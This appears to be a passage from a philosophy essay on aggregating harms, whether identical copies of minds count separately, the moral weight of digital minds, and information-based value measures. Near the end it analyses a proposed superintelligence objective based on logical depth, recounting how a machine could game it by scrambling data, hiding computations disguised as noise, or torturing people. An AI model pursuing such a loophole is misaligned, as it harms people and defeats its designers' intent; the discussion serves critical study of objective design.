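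A version that avoids this result must help A and C together. But B beats A and D beats C when each pair is compared separately, so A and C lose separately and win when merged. Horton presents these two results as a dilemma. Hart thinks the switch in the merged wards would be devastating, but that a version can avoid it. No version can avoid the clash between separate and merged comparisons, on Hart's view, but that clash is tolerable. It is unavoidable because A beats D and C beats B when the wards are paired differently, so one pairing favors B and D and the other favors A and C.

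Hart points out that the value of a combination often can't be worked out from the value of each part alone. A bookend is worth more with its partner, and a football team can lose even though each of its players is better than the opposing player in the same position. Under limited aggregation, the parts interact because claims compete. Once the dying man is in the merged ward, people with injured fingers can no longer press claims that were reasonable when paraplegia was the only competing harm.

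This defence works only for versions that avoid the switch, and Voorhoeve's rule does not always avoid it. The rule handles the merged wards correctly, favouring A and C by 408 to 10. But if eight people would each lose a limb and a thousand others would each lose a finger, it favours the second group by 1,000 to 16. If one dying person is then added to the first group and two to the second, the lost fingers become irrelevant and the rule favours the first group by 24 to 16, even though the second group gained more dying people.

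### Many choices and many small risks

The conflict is starker across a sequence of decisions. Wu describes six islands with different populations and an agent who knows it must choose between two of them on each of three days.

| Day | The agent saves | The agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

Limited aggregation supports every choice in the middle column. By Wednesday night, the agent has saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, when it could have saved twice as many of each.

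Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses risk to make a similar point. As Wu presents the argument, curing a stranger's headache can be right even if it carries a one-in-a-zillion chance of killing someone else. People accept risks of this kind when they drive to buy somebody aspirin. An agent could then cure a zillion headaches one by one, each time giving a different bystander one ticket in a zillion-ticket lottery whose winner dies. Each cure seems no different from the drive for aspirin, but together the cures are certain to kill one person. Limited aggregation forbids a single act with the same result.

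Wu replies that, on many views, a series of choices can be wrong even if each choice in it is right. If one more second of great pain would spare a hundred people an hour of it, perhaps a person should always accept that second. It does not follow that she must accept decades of pain, one second at a time. This weakens Horton's argument, because limited aggregation is not the only view that breaks the principle linking single choices to sequences. But the sufferer's pain accumulates, which explains why further seconds eventually become too much to ask of her. The agent on the islands suffers no such harm. If it knows what is coming, it has a strong reason to choose a plan for all three days and save the larger numbers.

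Limited aggregationists disagree about how to apply relevance to risks. On an ex ante approach, the agent discounts each person's claim by the probability of harm, so a tiny chance of death gives someone only a minor claim. On an ex post approach, the agent considers the harms that would actually occur, so whoever ends up dying has a claim against death, even if nobody yet knows who that will be.

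The ex ante and ex post approaches differ greatly when many people are exposed to a small risk. *Summary: Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, a forum post about work by Emma J. Curran, describes a donation that could either treat ten patients who will otherwise almost certainly die or halve a one-in-a-million risk of death from AI for each of 100 million people. Halving the risk prevents 50 deaths on average, but ex ante limited aggregation favours the ten, because none of the 100 million has a claim close to theirs. If risks of that size were independent, about 100 of the 100 million would die, and the chance that nobody would is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. An approach that dismisses each risk as trivial would then ignore deaths that are practically certain. The ex post approach counts those deaths, but it also implies that ordinary conveniences are wrong once enough people use them.

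### One minute from each of 100 million people

Suppose an online service adds a safety check that takes each of its 100 million users one minute. The total is about 190 years. Taurek would point out that nobody loses 190 years. On the additive view the total still matters, and if a minute of waiting is as bad as losing a minute of life, it is as bad as the deaths of nearly five people with forty years left to live. Waiting is probably less bad than that, since a minute spent waiting is usually better than a minute less of life. If it is a tenth as bad, the total is equivalent to about half a death.

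Under Voorhoeve's rule, a lost minute is irrelevant to a death, so the company should keep the check if removing it would kill one identifiable person. It doesn't need to work out how many lost minutes equal a death. The rule does allow minutes to be added up and compared with other minutes, so a check that delays 100 million people is worse than an equally effective one that delays 50 million people for the same time.

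However, safety checks rarely save identifiable people. Suppose this one lowers each user's risk of death by one in 100 million, which prevents one death on average. For someone with forty years left, the reduction is worth about 13 seconds of life expectancy. At the full exchange rate, the check takes more from every user than it gives back, so both the additive rule and ex ante limited aggregation favour removing it. Ex post limited aggregation favours keeping it, because no number of lost minutes can outweigh the death that would probably follow its removal. The company would then be imposing a check that each user has reason to refuse.

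The verdict can change again if the delays fall on the same people. Half a million such checks would take almost a year from each user. Limited aggregation restricts adding harms across people, but not within one person's life, so each user would have a claim against losing almost a year, which may well be relevant to a death. A designer who assesses each check separately would miss this total, because each check takes only a minute.

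## Whether exact copies count more than once

Every comparison so far took the number of victims as given. Yudkowsky's dust-speck puzzle explicitly set aside whether 3↑↑↑3 people could all be distinct. The number is in dispute for minds that run on computers, because a computer can run the same program on the same inputs any number of times.

### Duplication and unification

Bostrom calls the view that two identical brains have two streams of experience "Duplication", and the view that they have only one, with a redundant physical basis, "Unification". Both views are about the number of experiences, not the number of persons. One person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or two people might literally share one.

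Bostrom argues that the dispute is more than verbal because, although both sides agree about the physical facts, the two theses have different implications for ethics and for evidence. Suppose a technician is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. Duplication implies that she will create a second severe pain, while Unification implies that she will create no additional pain and so has no reason, on hedonistic grounds, to stop. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere.

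An infinite universe makes this worse. If chance processes can produce any given human brain state with some non-zero probability, then every such state almost certainly exists somewhere, whatever anyone does. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any pain. A 2008 mailing-list reply, *Re: Bostrom Paper*, calls it wishful thinking to reject Unification for this reason, and an unwelcome moral implication is indeed weak evidence about how many experiences exist. The reply also suggests that ethics survives because some histories are rarer than others. But that makes the frequency of an experience matter, which is close to counting copies.

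(Additive theorists have their own trouble with an infinite universe, because the total amount of pain is infinite either way. They can still compare two options by the difference between them, which is one more pain. Under Unification there is no difference to compare.)

The argument from evidence does not depend on moral intuitions. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 K. In a big enough universe, some observers with faulty instruments read 3.1 K. A reading of 2.7 K is still good evidence, because if that is the true temperature, far more observers will read 2.7 K than 3.1 K. Under Unification, each fully specific experience exists only once in such a universe. Readings of 3.1 K are then as numerous as readings of 2.7 K, whatever the true temperature, so measurements give no evidence of what it is.

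Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom could find. Zuboff imagines two identical brains on an operating table, receiving identical inputs, while a surgeon swaps matching pieces between them until all the matter has changed sides. He argues that if you were one of the brains, no single swap would move you, yet you would end up on the other side, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that each lump of brain matter has its own experience at every moment, and that it makes no difference which brain we say has moved.

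Two of these three arguments also count against the view that there are two experiences but that together they are no worse than one. On that view, the technician would still have no moral reason to stop, and in an infinite universe no act would make the world any worse. The argument from evidence does not count against it, because someone who holds this view agrees about how often each experience occurs.

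### Partly duplicated minds

If copying a mind creates a second experience, it should be possible to say when the second one begins. Bostrom assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious, and imagines splitting such a computer lengthwise. He starts with a single copper wire:

1. Current flows along the wire as the program runs.
2. An imaginary plane divides the wire along its length. No current happens to cross the plane.
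3. A thin sheet of insulation takes the place of the plane.
4. The two halves move far apart.

Doing the same to every wire, memory register and logic gate produces two computers. The second stream must begin at step 3, when the insulation goes in, because an imaginary plane changes nothing and step 4 only separates systems that already work independently. Before that, if the upper half were blocked, current would flow through the lower half instead. Afterwards, each half would compute its own result if its inputs changed.

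A supporter of Unification can object that the current flows exactly as it did before, since the insulation blocks nothing that was going to cross. It seems strange that the insulation could double the amount of pain. Bostrom accepts the result because he thinks that what a system would do under other conditions helps determine how many minds it contains. Someone who thinks that experience depends only on what actually happens in the circuit will want to reject it.

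Step 3 can also happen gradually, and the outcome depends on how.

| Change to the computer | Resulting experience, on Bostrom's account |
|---|---|
| Every gate has a twin, but the outputs of each pair rejoin immediately | One stream |
| A large part of the circuit runs separately for a while | One stream, plus a full duplicate of whatever that part would produce alone |
| The whole circuit runs separately | Two streams |
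| Imperfect insulation leaves the halves partly independent throughout | Possibly between one and two streams |

In the second row, part of the experience exists twice. In the last row, the entire experience exists more than once but less than twice, which is much harder to make sense of. Bostrom argues that a single computer built from unreliable parts would raise the same puzzle. For example, an AND gate should output 1 only when both inputs are 1, but an unreliable one might give the correct output with probability 0.99. A thousand such operations would all be correct only about four times in 100,000. If a whole run did come out right by luck, it would be unclear whether the program had run or a series of accidents had imitated it.

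If a computer's gates have sound mechanisms that occasionally fail, Bostrom would say that the program ran when none of them failed, but not when some failed and produced the right output by accident. But the gates might instead be probabilistic by nature, with no sound mechanism underneath. We can then imagine a range of computers from perfectly reliable to purely random, with no obvious point where experience suddenly stops. He concludes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly along this range, so a machine might have 0.85 of a stream of experience. The pain would feel exactly the same to the sufferer, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do.

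He also considers the view that the number of minds in such cases is indeterminate, and treats fractions as a way to make the ordinary concept more precise. An additive rule can use the fractions directly, so 0.3 of a pain with disvalue 10 contributes 3. A rule that counts copies once must also specify how to combine fractions. If two machines each produce 0.6 of the same pain, taking the larger quantity gives 0.6, while capping the sum at one gives 1.

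### A hundred identical simulations

Wei Dai (2009), in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, asks what the copies are worth. You learn that you and all other humans live in a simulation. A hundred identical copies of it run on separate servers and will almost certainly stay in step until the end of the universe. The organisation that maintains them is nearly out of money and has two options:

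- **A:** keep one copy running and shut down the other 99.
- **B:** bet everything at 99:1. With probability 0.01 all 100 copies survive, and otherwise none does.

Each option saves one copy on average, so the organisation, which follows a version of utilitarianism, is indifferent between them. Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would. Dai explains this preference with an intuition called "identical copy immortality": extra copies of a person add little value, and destroying some of them does little harm as long as one survives. If identical copies count only once, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.01. Dai thinks the same intuition leads people to place a low value on a universe that a misguided AI has filled with copies of one blissful mind.

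Similarly, someone might pay to have a simulation of herself run in pleasant surroundings, but pay nothing for a second computer next to it doing exactly the same thing. Unless the second computer is a backup, buying it can seem as pointless as doubling every transistor in a chip to make its calculations matter more. She might pay for both if the computers broadcast to regions of space that can never contact each other, because different audiences would then learn about her. But she would then be paying to be known about, which leaves open how much the experiences are worth in themselves.

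Some commenters on Dai's post explain the preference for A without discounting copies. One attributes it to risk aversion. Another replies that people avoid risking money because each additional dollar is worth less to them, so we would still need to explain why the last simulation matters less than the first. Risk aversion could also be an attitude separate from diminishing value, as alternatives to expected utility theory allow.

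It would help to tell these explanations apart if the two options stayed the same but the hundred simulations contained nothing but suffering. Someone who discounts copies should then choose B, because a 1% chance of suffering that counts once is better than certain suffering. Someone who dislikes gambling with large stakes should still choose A. A person who chooses A in both versions is probably responding to the risk.

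The original case also involves the survival of all humanity, as far as anyone inside the simulation knows. A commenter compares the copies to a hundred manuscripts of a text from a lost culture. Preserving one manuscript for certain is obviously better than gambling on saving them all, since one is enough to preserve the text. A history can likewise be worth continuing for its own sake, and one copy is enough for that. This reasoning doesn't show whether a hundred pains are worse than one.

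Another commenter adds to the example fifty copies that are already guaranteed to survive elsewhere. If copies strictly count only once, it no longer matters whether the organisation chooses A, chooses B, or switches everything off and spends the money on something else. The commenter finds indifference between A and B more plausible with the extra copies, but still thinks both are better than switching everything off. Additive theorists can explain both judgments.

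One commenter disagreed with Dai's preference for A and would choose B, because A makes 99 deaths certain while B at least gives everyone a chance together. In a forum poll the following year, *What value extra copies*, one respondent took the opposite side, writing, "If the copies don't diverge their value is zero." Dai asked in the comments whether the preference for A comes from a partial belief in Unification or from the ethical view that two identical streams are not twice as valuable as one. The thought experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because both lead to choosing A.

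In another case from the comments, an AI at a cinema can pay 10 units of value to see a film worth 100 to it, or pay 1,000 to become ten thousand copies that all watch the film and then merge back into one. If every viewing counts, the AI gains 999,000 from the second offer, compared with 90 from the first. If the viewings count only once, it loses 900 on the second offer. The commenter thinks a sane AI would decline that offer. That seems right if the AI wants the memory of a good film, since it ends up with one memory either way. The answer is less clear if the ten thousand copies watch something agonising instead and we ask whether the AI was harmed.

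### The finite number of human minds

If more people exist than there are possible lives, some of them must be copies, by the pigeonhole principle. A region with the size and mass of a human brain can hold fewer than 10⁴³ bits of information, on a standard physical bound. A span of 120 years contains fewer than 10⁵³ of the shortest intervals that physicists consider meaningful. Even if a brain could change completely in each interval, a complete record of what happens in it over a lifetime would take fewer than 10⁹⁶ bits, so there are fewer than 2^(10⁹⁶) possible lives.

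That number has fewer than 10⁹⁶ digits. A tower of 3s five levels high has so many digits that their count is itself a number 3.6 trillion digits long. Yudkowsky's tower is far taller, so almost all of the victims in the dust-speck puzzle would have to be exact copies of other victims. If copies count only once, there is a limit to the total badness of human suffering, provided no single life can be infinitely bad. That limit would not apply to larger minds, which could have more possible states and perhaps worse ones.

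This supports the view that torture is worse than any number of specks only if we sort the specks much more coarsely than by whole lives. The chain of small steps from torture to specks needed only about 10⁶⁰³¹ victims, and there are far more possible human lives than that. Suppose instead that only the brief experience of having a speck in one's eye matters, regardless of the life around it. If those experiences can differ in fewer than about 20,000 bits, there are fewer than 10⁶⁰³¹ of them.

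None of this affects ordinary disasters, because 33 yes-or-no differences are enough to tell apart everyone now alive. The argument could matter sooner for very simple minds. If an animal's painful moments could differ in only 40 yes-or-no ways, there would be about a trillion kinds of them, and a large enough population would soon repeat them all.

### When copies are slightly different

Suppose a company runs a thousand identical simulations of a suffering mind in a windowless room. If exact copies count only once, the total harm equals that of one simulation. If an engineer then gives each simulated room a slightly different shade of wallpaper, the copies are no longer exact and the total rises a thousandfold. On this view, the engineer could undo 99.9% of the harm by restoring the original wallpaper, without relieving anyone's pain.

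A defender of counting exact copies once can say that only differences in the experience itself matter, so a difference in shade that nobody can detect does not count, though a barely noticeable one would still turn one harm into two. The more natural fix is to count near-copies as little more than one harm and give them more combined weight the less alike they are, but that rule no longer treats exact copies as a special case.

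An agent that counts exact copies only once must also compare their whole histories, including what would have happened later. Suppose two copies have run identically for years but will receive different letters tomorrow. If the operator shuts one down tonight, its past experiences were duplicated, but a future that nobody else would have had is lost. Dai's case avoids this problem by stipulating that the copies will never diverge. Because of molecular noise, real brains would almost never match for even a moment.

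### Copies in other worlds

*The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* uses the name "Ignore-Copies" for the view that extra copies of an experience have no moral significance. The argument for this view is that the number of physical copies is not well defined, so it cannot matter. Splitting a wire lengthwise shows why somemight think the number is not well defined, although Bostrom's fractions are an attempt to define it.

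As the forum post on non-linear scaling points out, the view that exact copies count only once is hard to combine with reading probabilities as counts of worlds. Suppose a bet pays a dollar in 99 worlds and loses two dollars in one, and the 99 winners are exact copies of one another. If the winners count only once, the bet gains one dollar and loses two, so it looks like a bad bet despite a 99% chance of winning.

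| Rule | Value of the bet |
|---|---|
| Every copy counts | 99 × 1 − 2 = 97 |
| Exact copies count once | 1 − 2 = −1 |

An agent that counted exact copies only once would refuse the bet even if there were a million winning worlds. It could no longer treat a likely outcome as more important than an unlikely one. Making the winners slightly different restores their full weight, but then the value of the bet depends on irrelevant details. For example, if each world contains a hundred-sided die showing a different number, the winners count separately once they look at the die, but only once between them if it stays in a locked box.

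*The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* argues that an agent need not count worlds in this way even under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. Each branch has a weight, and the Born rule, which physicists use to predict how often each result occurs, gives the probability from that weight. The theory therefore does not hold that when one result is twice as likely as another, twice as many copies of the observer see it. The post also argues that a tension remains, because some of the most appealing ways to derive the Born rule from many-worlds lose much of their support if the number of copies doesn't matter.

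An agent could take the Born weights as basic and ignore copies only within a branch. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the bet is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97, so the agent accepts it. The agent then needs to explain why the weight of a branch matters when the thickness of a computer's wires does not. A partial answer is that branch weights, unlike wire thickness, can be used to predict what observers will see.

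Dai also worries that if copies of us live on in other quantum branches, identical copy immortality seems to imply that we shouldn't much mind dying in this one. Dai does not accept that, but admits to having no theory of why the intuition applies to nearby copies and not to other branches. Comparing whole histories helps a little, because a person who dies here loses years that would have differed from the survivors' years, so even a strict rule about exact copies would count that loss.

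### A decision theory with no count of copies

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, reach a similar position from the theory of artificial agents. They describe a universe of physical states and programs in which the agent is one of the programs, whereas most formal models sharply separate an agent from its environment. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform takes a hypothesis about how the physical states and programs are related and derives which facts about the programs' outputs are present in the physical world. Roughly, it identifies the computations that the universe runs.

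The agent tries to minimise a loss that depends on the outputs of programs and on which computations are physically realised. The loss does not depend on how many machines carry out a given computation, so a second machine doing exactly the same work leaves it unchanged, unless the two together realise some further computation. The agent can still care about quantities within a computation. Kosoy and Appel describe one that maximises the number of gliders, a type of moving pattern, in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world. That number is part of the computation's result, so running the world on two computers would not double it.

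This has a serious defect as a theory of repeated harms, because it implies that adding a suffering mind can never make an outcome worse, whether or not a copy already exists. The bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a computation but can never rule one out, since a closer look at the physical details might always reveal more. The loss is therefore required never to rise when more computations are realised. In the version for selfish agents, the best-off copy determines the loss, so an agent with one happy copy would be indifferent to the torture of another. Kosoy and Appel call this odd, noting that people can apparently imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They suggest several possible responses, including that something is wrong with the formalism. The theory shows that a precise account of agency doesn't need to count copies, but it gives little reason to think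 that the number of copies is irrelevant to harm.

### Counting AI systems

When the victims are software, their number can depend on how an operator arranges the hardware. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom point out that mass-produced digital minds could together gain vast benefits from relatively small amounts of resources, which would give them superhumanly strong claims on those resources. The strength of these claims depends partly on how many minds there are.

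Suppose that a language model can suffer, which nobody has established. The model runs on 40 servers, each handling 25 conversations at once, and all the users are abusive. Each reply takes 300 steps to generate.

| What counts as one victim | Number of victims |
|---|---|
| The trained model | 1 |
| Each server running it | 40 |
| Each conversation | 1,000 |
| Each step in each conversation | 300,000 |

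Bostrom's test for separate streams can be applied to a server that processes 25 conversations together, using the same chip and stored parameters. If changing one conversation would leave the other 24 unchanged, they are independent in the same way as the two halves of the split computer, which favours counting conversations rather than servers. The test does not settle whether a conversation that stops on Monday and resumes on a different server on Tuesday has the same subject throughout, because Bostrom deliberately left personal identity aside.

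Under limited aggregation, it matters whether the thousand conversations belong to one subject or a thousand. A thousand mild harms to one subject may add up to a grave claim, but if each harm falls on a different subject, each has only a mild claim, and all those claims may be irrelevant when a human life is at stake. The additive rule gives the same total in both cases, as long as the experiences are the same.

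Suppose all thousand conversations open with the same distressing text. If the servers process it separately in exactly the same way, there are a thousand identical runs. An operator can save money by processing the text once and reusing the stored intermediate results. Under Duplication, this reduces the number of experiences from a thousand to one. Under Unification, there is only one experience either way, so reusing the results makes no moral difference. Once the users type different things, the conversations diverge, and a rule that discounts only exact copies counts all thousand.

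If every running copy has full moral weight, anyone with enough hardware can create new claims on other people's resources by running more copies. A commenter on Dai's post, worried about people packing elections with copies of themselves, proposes that all copies of an uploaded person share one vote and one person's moral weight. This rule is sensible for elections but works badly for harms. If a person made 999 copies that went on to live different lives, torturing one of them would count for a thousandth as much as torturing someone who had never made a copy.

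## Measuring value by information content or description length

A rule that counts exact copies once does not cover near-copies, such as the thousand simulated rooms that differ only in their wallpaper. A rule for near-copies has to measure how much two experiences have in common, and description length is one way to do so. If a single short text can describe a thousand experiences together, they are nearly the same. Some writers go further and propose that the value of an outcome is the length of its description, or a related quantity.

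### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. In the notation of Zenil (2018), in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*,

K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}

where |p| is the length of program p, and U is a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other computer if someone gives it the right program.

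A string of a million digits that alternates 0 and 1 may take only about a hundred bits to describe, because a short program can print "01" half a million times. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than the string itself, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. At any given length, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself.

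Joint complexity, K(x, y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs both x and y. Let x be the million coin flips, and let y be the same sequence with the 0s and 1s swapped. Each takes about a million bits alone. Together they also take about a million, because a program can print x and then print it again with the digits swapped. If y were a fresh set of flips, the two would take about two million.

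For n exact copies of x, a program needs only x, the number n and a short instruction to repeat. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n digits, so

K(n copies of x) ≈ K(x) + log₂ n

The logarithm is about 10 for a thousand copies and 20 for a million, so going from a thousand copies to a million adds about 10 bits. If x is a million bits long, that raises the total by about 0.001 per cent.

The formula is only approximate, because some large numbers have short descriptions. "2 to the power of 1,000" takes a few symbols, while most numbers just below it take about a thousand bits. An agent that measured disvalue directly by K would sometimes count more copies of a pain as slightly less bad than fewer copies.

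### Information utilitarianism

*Information Utilitarianism* (Heyman, 2021) bases an ethical theory on joint complexity. The theory responds to a version of the monoculture problem in which a superintelligent total utilitarian fills the universe with copies of one happy life.

The theory starts from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role. On this view, an octopus and a human can both feel pain despite having very different nervous systems, because each has an internal state that responds to damage and drives avoidance. Heyman infers that happiness and suffering are fundamentally descriptions, and so information. The natural way to add up information is to measure it jointly, without counting the same part twice. Heyman therefore proposes replacing the utilitarian sum of intensities with the joint information content of all happy experiences. Heyman gives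 Kolmogorov complexity as an example of how to measure this, but leaves open whether it is exactly the right measure.

This replacement implies that the intensity of an experience is the same thing as the amount of information in it. Heyman sees some appeal in this because it might explain John Stuart Mill's claim that sophisticated pleasures are worth more than simple ones.

The step from functionalism to joint information is the weakest part of the argument. Functionalism is a theory of what makes a state a pain, and it doesn't settle how many pains there are when two machines play the same causal role at once. Bostrom assumes that computers can be conscious and still defends Duplication. A novel is also information, but counting the copies a shop has sold is different from measuring the length of the text.

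For readers who doubt that intensity is information, Heyman offers a variant with a scaling factor. If experience i has intensity Iᵢ and description eᵢ, the total value is

V = (ΣIᵢ / ΣK(eᵢ)) × K(e₁, …, eₙ)

When the experiences have nothing in common, their joint complexity equals the sum of their separate complexities, and V is the sum of their intensities. When all n experiences are identical, V is close to the intensity of a single experience.

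This variant goes wrong when an outcome contains both repeated and unrepeated harms. Suppose one person suffers a torture of intensity 1,000, and each harm takes 1,000 bits to describe. The torture alone has a disvalue of 1,000. Adding a million identical headaches of intensity 1 raises the sum of intensities about a thousandfold, to 1,001,000. It raises the sum of the separate complexities about a millionfold, to a billion bits, but only about doubles the joint complexity, to 2,020 bits. The total disvalue falls to about 2, so the variant treats the outcome as almost 500 times less bad than the torture alone, because the discount for repeated headaches also applies to the torture. Computing the factor separately for each type of harm would fix this, but an agent would then have to sort harms into types again, which a joint description was meant to make unnecessary.

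One of Heyman's tentative suggestions for handling suffering is to subtract the joint information of all suffering from the joint information of all happiness. Heyman concedes that this discounts repeated suffering as heavily as repeated joy, and asks whether a torture victim should feel better on learning that someone else is suffering nearly the same torture. A defender can answer that the torture is just as bad for each victim and that only its contribution to the whole outcome shrinks. But if two victims have identical experiences, freeing both removes all of their measured suffering, while freeing one removes only about one bit, so under this measure a rescuer who can reach only one has almost no reason to help.

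Heyman is too optimistic in expecting that a superintelligent agent with this goal would create a vast variety of happy beings and keep humanity and other existing species because replacing them would waste effort. The goal has no upper limit, so the agent would compare keeping humans with other uses of the same matter and energy. Human experiences overlap a great deal, so other uses might yield more joint information. The agent would also have little reason to avoid using the labour of a million identical suffering minds, because the copies after the first would together lower its measure of value by only about 20 bits.

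### Victims who are similar but distinct

Real victims are never exact copies. Heyman gives no figures for them, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose describing a certain kind of painful death takes 1,000,000 bits that are the same for every victim, plus 100 bits for the details unique to each. The joint information for n victims is then 1,000,000 + 100n bits.

| Victims | Joint information in bits | Ratio to the row above |
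|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,100 | |
| 1,000 | 1,100,000 | 1.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 101,000,000 | 92 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 100,001,000,000 | 990 |

A thousand deaths come out only about 10% worse than one, but a million are 92 times as bad as a thousand. The rule is nearly flat up to a few thousand victims and nearly additive beyond a few hundred thousand. The turn comes at around 10,000, where the individual bits add up to as much as the shared ones. (The description here lists victims in a fixed order. Without an order, a million victims would take about 82 million bits, and the ratio would be about 76.)

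Measuring value by description length does not make it saturate, because each death after the first adds the same 100 bits of disvalue. The first death counts about 10,000 times as much as any later one. This is an odd pattern for a theory of harm, since people who think repetition matters less usually expect the tenth death to count for more than the ten-thousandth.

Ten ferry deaths have a disvalue of 1,001,000 bits, and a hundred plant deaths, weighted by a probability of one quarter, have an expected disvalue of 252,500, so the rescue crew goes to the ferry. But if similar deaths have already happened, their description already contains the shared million bits. The ferry deaths then add only 1,000 bits and the plant deaths an expected 2,500, so the crew goes to the plant. Since many people have already died by fire and by poison, an information utilitarian who counts the whole of history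 should treat deaths as almost additive in ordinary disasters.

The result depends on how many bits describe the individual. If each victim's own memories and thoughts took 10 million bits, a thousand victims would score 909 times as much as one, even without a background. The rule handles differences in wallpaper well. Giving each of a thousand simulated rooms wallpaper in one of a thousand shades takes 10 bits per room, so the total rises by about 1% rather than a thousandfold.

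### Logical depth

Kolmogorov complexity is highest for random strings, so it is a poor measure of what people value. In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye seek an ethics that any intelligent being could use, including machines and extraterrestrials. They base it instead on logical depth, which Charles Bennett introduced in 1988. The logical depth of a string is the time its shortest program takes to produce it.

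| String | Description length | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Very short | Low |
| A million coin flips | About a million bits | Low |
| The first million digits of π | Very short | High |

Noise scores low because its shortest program contains the string itself and only has to print it. The program for π is short but has to compute the digits. Bennett's full definition, as Zenil describes it, also considers programs slightly longer than the shortest. Otherwise a string could count as deep just because a slow program was one bit shorter than a fast one.

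Vidal and Delahaye propose that agents should preserve, augment and recursively promote organised complexity, which they measure by depth. Promoting it recursively means supporting whatever preserves and augments it, such as a tax that funds libraries. On this view, killing a person is bad because it destroys a structure that took a long history to build, and the last members of a species deserve more care than members of a species with millions left. Applied strictly, the view would also value a genius above an average person. Vidal and Delahaye avoid this by appealing to the social advantages of equal rights, a reason that does not come from the measure itself.

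Logical depth alone does not settle how to weigh repeated harms. Two identical books in a library together have about the depth of one. An agent that maximises the depth of the whole collection therefore gains almost nothing from the second book, while an agent that adds up the depths of the separate books counts both in full. Vidal and Delahaye list both goals, along with others such as raising the least complex component, and argue, fairly, that every theory of value faces the same choice.

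The result for people also depends on where the computation starts. Vidal and Delahaye ask whether a person's history begins at birth, at the parents' birth, at the origin of life or with the universe, but leave the question open. If we use years as a rough measure of computation and count from birth, two forty-year-olds have twice as much history as one. If we count from the origin of life on Earth, they share nearly all of their history, and the second person adds about one part in a hundred million.

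Zenil, who discussed the idea at length with Vidal and Delahaye, thinks it is somewhat useful as a general direction but little help with particular decisions. It favours funding science and museums, but it doesn't settle whether to torture an animal or kill a neighbour, because either act might raise or lower the depth of the world in the long run. Vidal and Delahaye cite Bitcoin's transaction record as an example of something deep, and Zenil replies that mining bitcoins uses electricity to increase depth with no evident benefit.

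### Depth as a goal for a superintelligence

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Proposal*, suggests logical depth as an objective for a machine that could optimise anything. Its author wanted a formula that would stop such a machine from wiping out humanity, and revised the first version in a second post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*. The machine should maximise

g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h)

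where u is a description of the universe at some future time, h is a description of humanity when the machine starts, D(u) is the depth of u, and D(u/h) is the time needed to compute u by a program that already has h.

In effect, g measures how much computing time h saves. If the machine covers the planet in crystals unrelated to humanity, knowing about humanity doesn't speed up computing the result, so the two terms are equal and g is zero. If human culture instead continues for thousands of years, a program that starts from h can skip computing everything that led up to it, and g is high.

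Commenters described ways to get a high score without a good future. A machine could repeatedly feed h through a scrambling function, as software does to make passwords harder to crack, and fill the universe with the output. The author was not persuaded that this would maximise g. Another commenter showed how one agent can send another a deep message disguised as noise, so a machine might hide deep computations where nobody would recognise them. In that exchange, the author accepted that something was seriously wrong with the formulas in the first post.

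The revised formula has a simpler problem. In the first discussion, the author gave a rough inequality under which h can shorten a computation by no more than the depth of h, D(h). If that is right, g can never exceed D(h). An exact archive of humanity, made on the day the machine starts, would already reach that limit, so the machine would gain nothing by letting anyone live on afterward.

The formula does not account for pain either. One commenter asked whether the machine would prefer a future in which he stubs his toe to an otherwise identical one in which he doesn't. The author answered that the aim was to keep humanity in existence, and that people stub their toes all the time without endangering it. The commenter also pointed out that people might produce the most depth in agony, because pain makes them think frantically. A machine with this goal would then have a reason to torture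 as many people as possible.

### Description length as a weight on experiences

Description length can also determine how much weight each experience gets, with its badness measured separately, and this greatly changes how copies count. The best-known theory of this kind is UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"). According to a wiki page, *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed it on a mailing list and later gave it up for another approach. The theory is meant to give the probability that an observer is having one experience rather than another. *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* presents a similar theory, in which the probability of an experience falls exponentially with the complexity of specifying the computation behind it.

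Imagine writing a program by flipping a coin for each bit. A particular program of length |p| comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so the weight of an experience x is

m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that output x

A program can output a human experience by simulating the universe and then picking out the place where the experience occurs. Suppose that the laws and starting conditions take 500 bits and an address takes 200. An experience that occurs once has a weight of 2^(−700). If it occurs at a thousand places, there are a thousand programs of that length, one for each address, and their weights add up to 1,000 × 2^(−700), or about 2^(−690). An agent that multiplies the weight of a pain by its intensity would therefore count a thousand copies as a thousand times as bad as one.

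Here, finding any one of a thousand copies takes about 10 fewer bits than finding a lone copy, and each bit saved doubles the weight, so the thousand copies get about a thousand times the weight of one. Under joint information, listing the thousand copies adds only about 10 bits to the description of one. In Dai's case of the hundred simulations, an agent with these weights would be indifferent between saving one copy for certain and a 1% chance of saving all hundred. An agent maximising joint information would rate the certain option almost a hundred times as good.

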